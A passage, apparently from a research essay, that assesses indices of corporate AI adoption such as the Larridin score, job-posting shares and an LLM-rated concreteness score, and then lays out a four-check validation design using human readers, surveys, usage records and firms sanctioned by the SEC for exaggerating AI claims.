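Larridin's score is significantly associated with growth only when the regression leaves out company size. An index user who left size out would have credited AI with growth that large companies in this sample had anyway. Job postings are never significantly associated with growth, but this is not a fair test of whether they predict it, because the researchers collected the postings after the quarter in question.

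The concreteness score is the only one that remains significant with all the controls. A language model gave each annual report a low score if it contained only buzzwords and a high score if it described AI systems in use with measured results. The score's significance supports the idea that what a company says about its AI is more informative than how often it mentions it. The paper makes the stronger claim that counting AI mentions is uninformative, but reports no test of this. The concreteness result is also fairly fragile, since it is no longer significant among the 196 companies with complete data. Another possible explanation for the result is that growing companies may have more results to write about.

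The study also measured the AI share of postings twice, about a month apart, which tests reliability. The two rankings of 226 companies had a correlation of 0.54. The periods overlapped by several days, so some of the same postings may appear in both, and the true figure could be lower. If reliability is 0.54, a month of postings cannot correlate with true AI hiring at more than about 0.73, the square root of 0.54. Longer periods are better. The standard formula for the reliability of k months combined is

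reliability = k × 0.54 / (1 + (k − 1) × 0.54)

which gives 0.93 for 12 months, if the errors in different months are unrelated. A company that puts the same stray phrase in all its advertisements would repeat the error every month, and the measure would be reliably wrong.

### A validation design

To validate an index like Wang and Wu's, a researcher could combine four checks, each aimed at a different weakness. Current data would be best, because many startups from the 2010s have closed and the survivors are not typical.

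The cheapest check is to have people read a sample of the documents. Two readers who don't know the firms' scores would decide whether each document describes the firm's own AI and whether that AI is in use, planned or only mentioned. With 400 flagged documents from each source, the researcher could estimate a precision of 80 percent to within about 4 percentage points. The readers should be human, at least for this sample, because two automated systems can make the same mistakes. Li and colleagues found about 90 percent agreement between their classifier and the labels on 657 postings, but those labels came from Larridin's own automated system.

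The second check is a survey of the same firms. If the researcher surveyed 300 startups and the index had a correlation of 0.5 with their answers, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 0.41 to 0.58. With 50 startups, it would run from about 0.26 to 0.68. The sample should include many startups with no AI mentions, since silent users, which use AI without mentioning it, would be among them. The researcher could then read every document from the silent users to learn why the index missed them.

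The survey questions should cover more than whether the firm uses AI. The UK Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* covers the share of staff who use AI, how often they use it, the business areas involved and the money spent. A survey of capability should also cover which AI systems the startup runs, who built them and how it knows they work. Asking both a manager and an engineer at each firm would show how much the answers depend on who responds.

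Usage records would provide a check that doesn't depend on people's opinions of their own firms. With the startups' permission, the researcher could collect the number of active accounts, the volume of requests to AI services and the computing time spent on each firm's own models. These records measure how heavily a firm uses AI, including unpaid use if the firm logs it. They don't measure ability, because a badly designed system can use more computing time than a good one. The index should agree more closely with usage and survey answers than with total job posts or total news coverage, and the researcher should commit to that standard before seeing the results.

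The last check is to run the index on firms known to have exaggerated their AI capability, such as Delphia, Presto and the other companies in the SEC's cases. The researcher would compare each firm's score in the years of its misleading statements with the scores of several honest firms of similar size, age and industry. If the exaggerators score as high as honest firms with working AI, the index can't distinguish the two. There are too few cases to estimate an error rate, and firms that regulators caught may have exaggerated more clumsily than most. The researcher would also have to leave out everything published after the investigation became public, because a report that the SEC had fined Delphia over its AI claims would otherwise raise Delphia's score.
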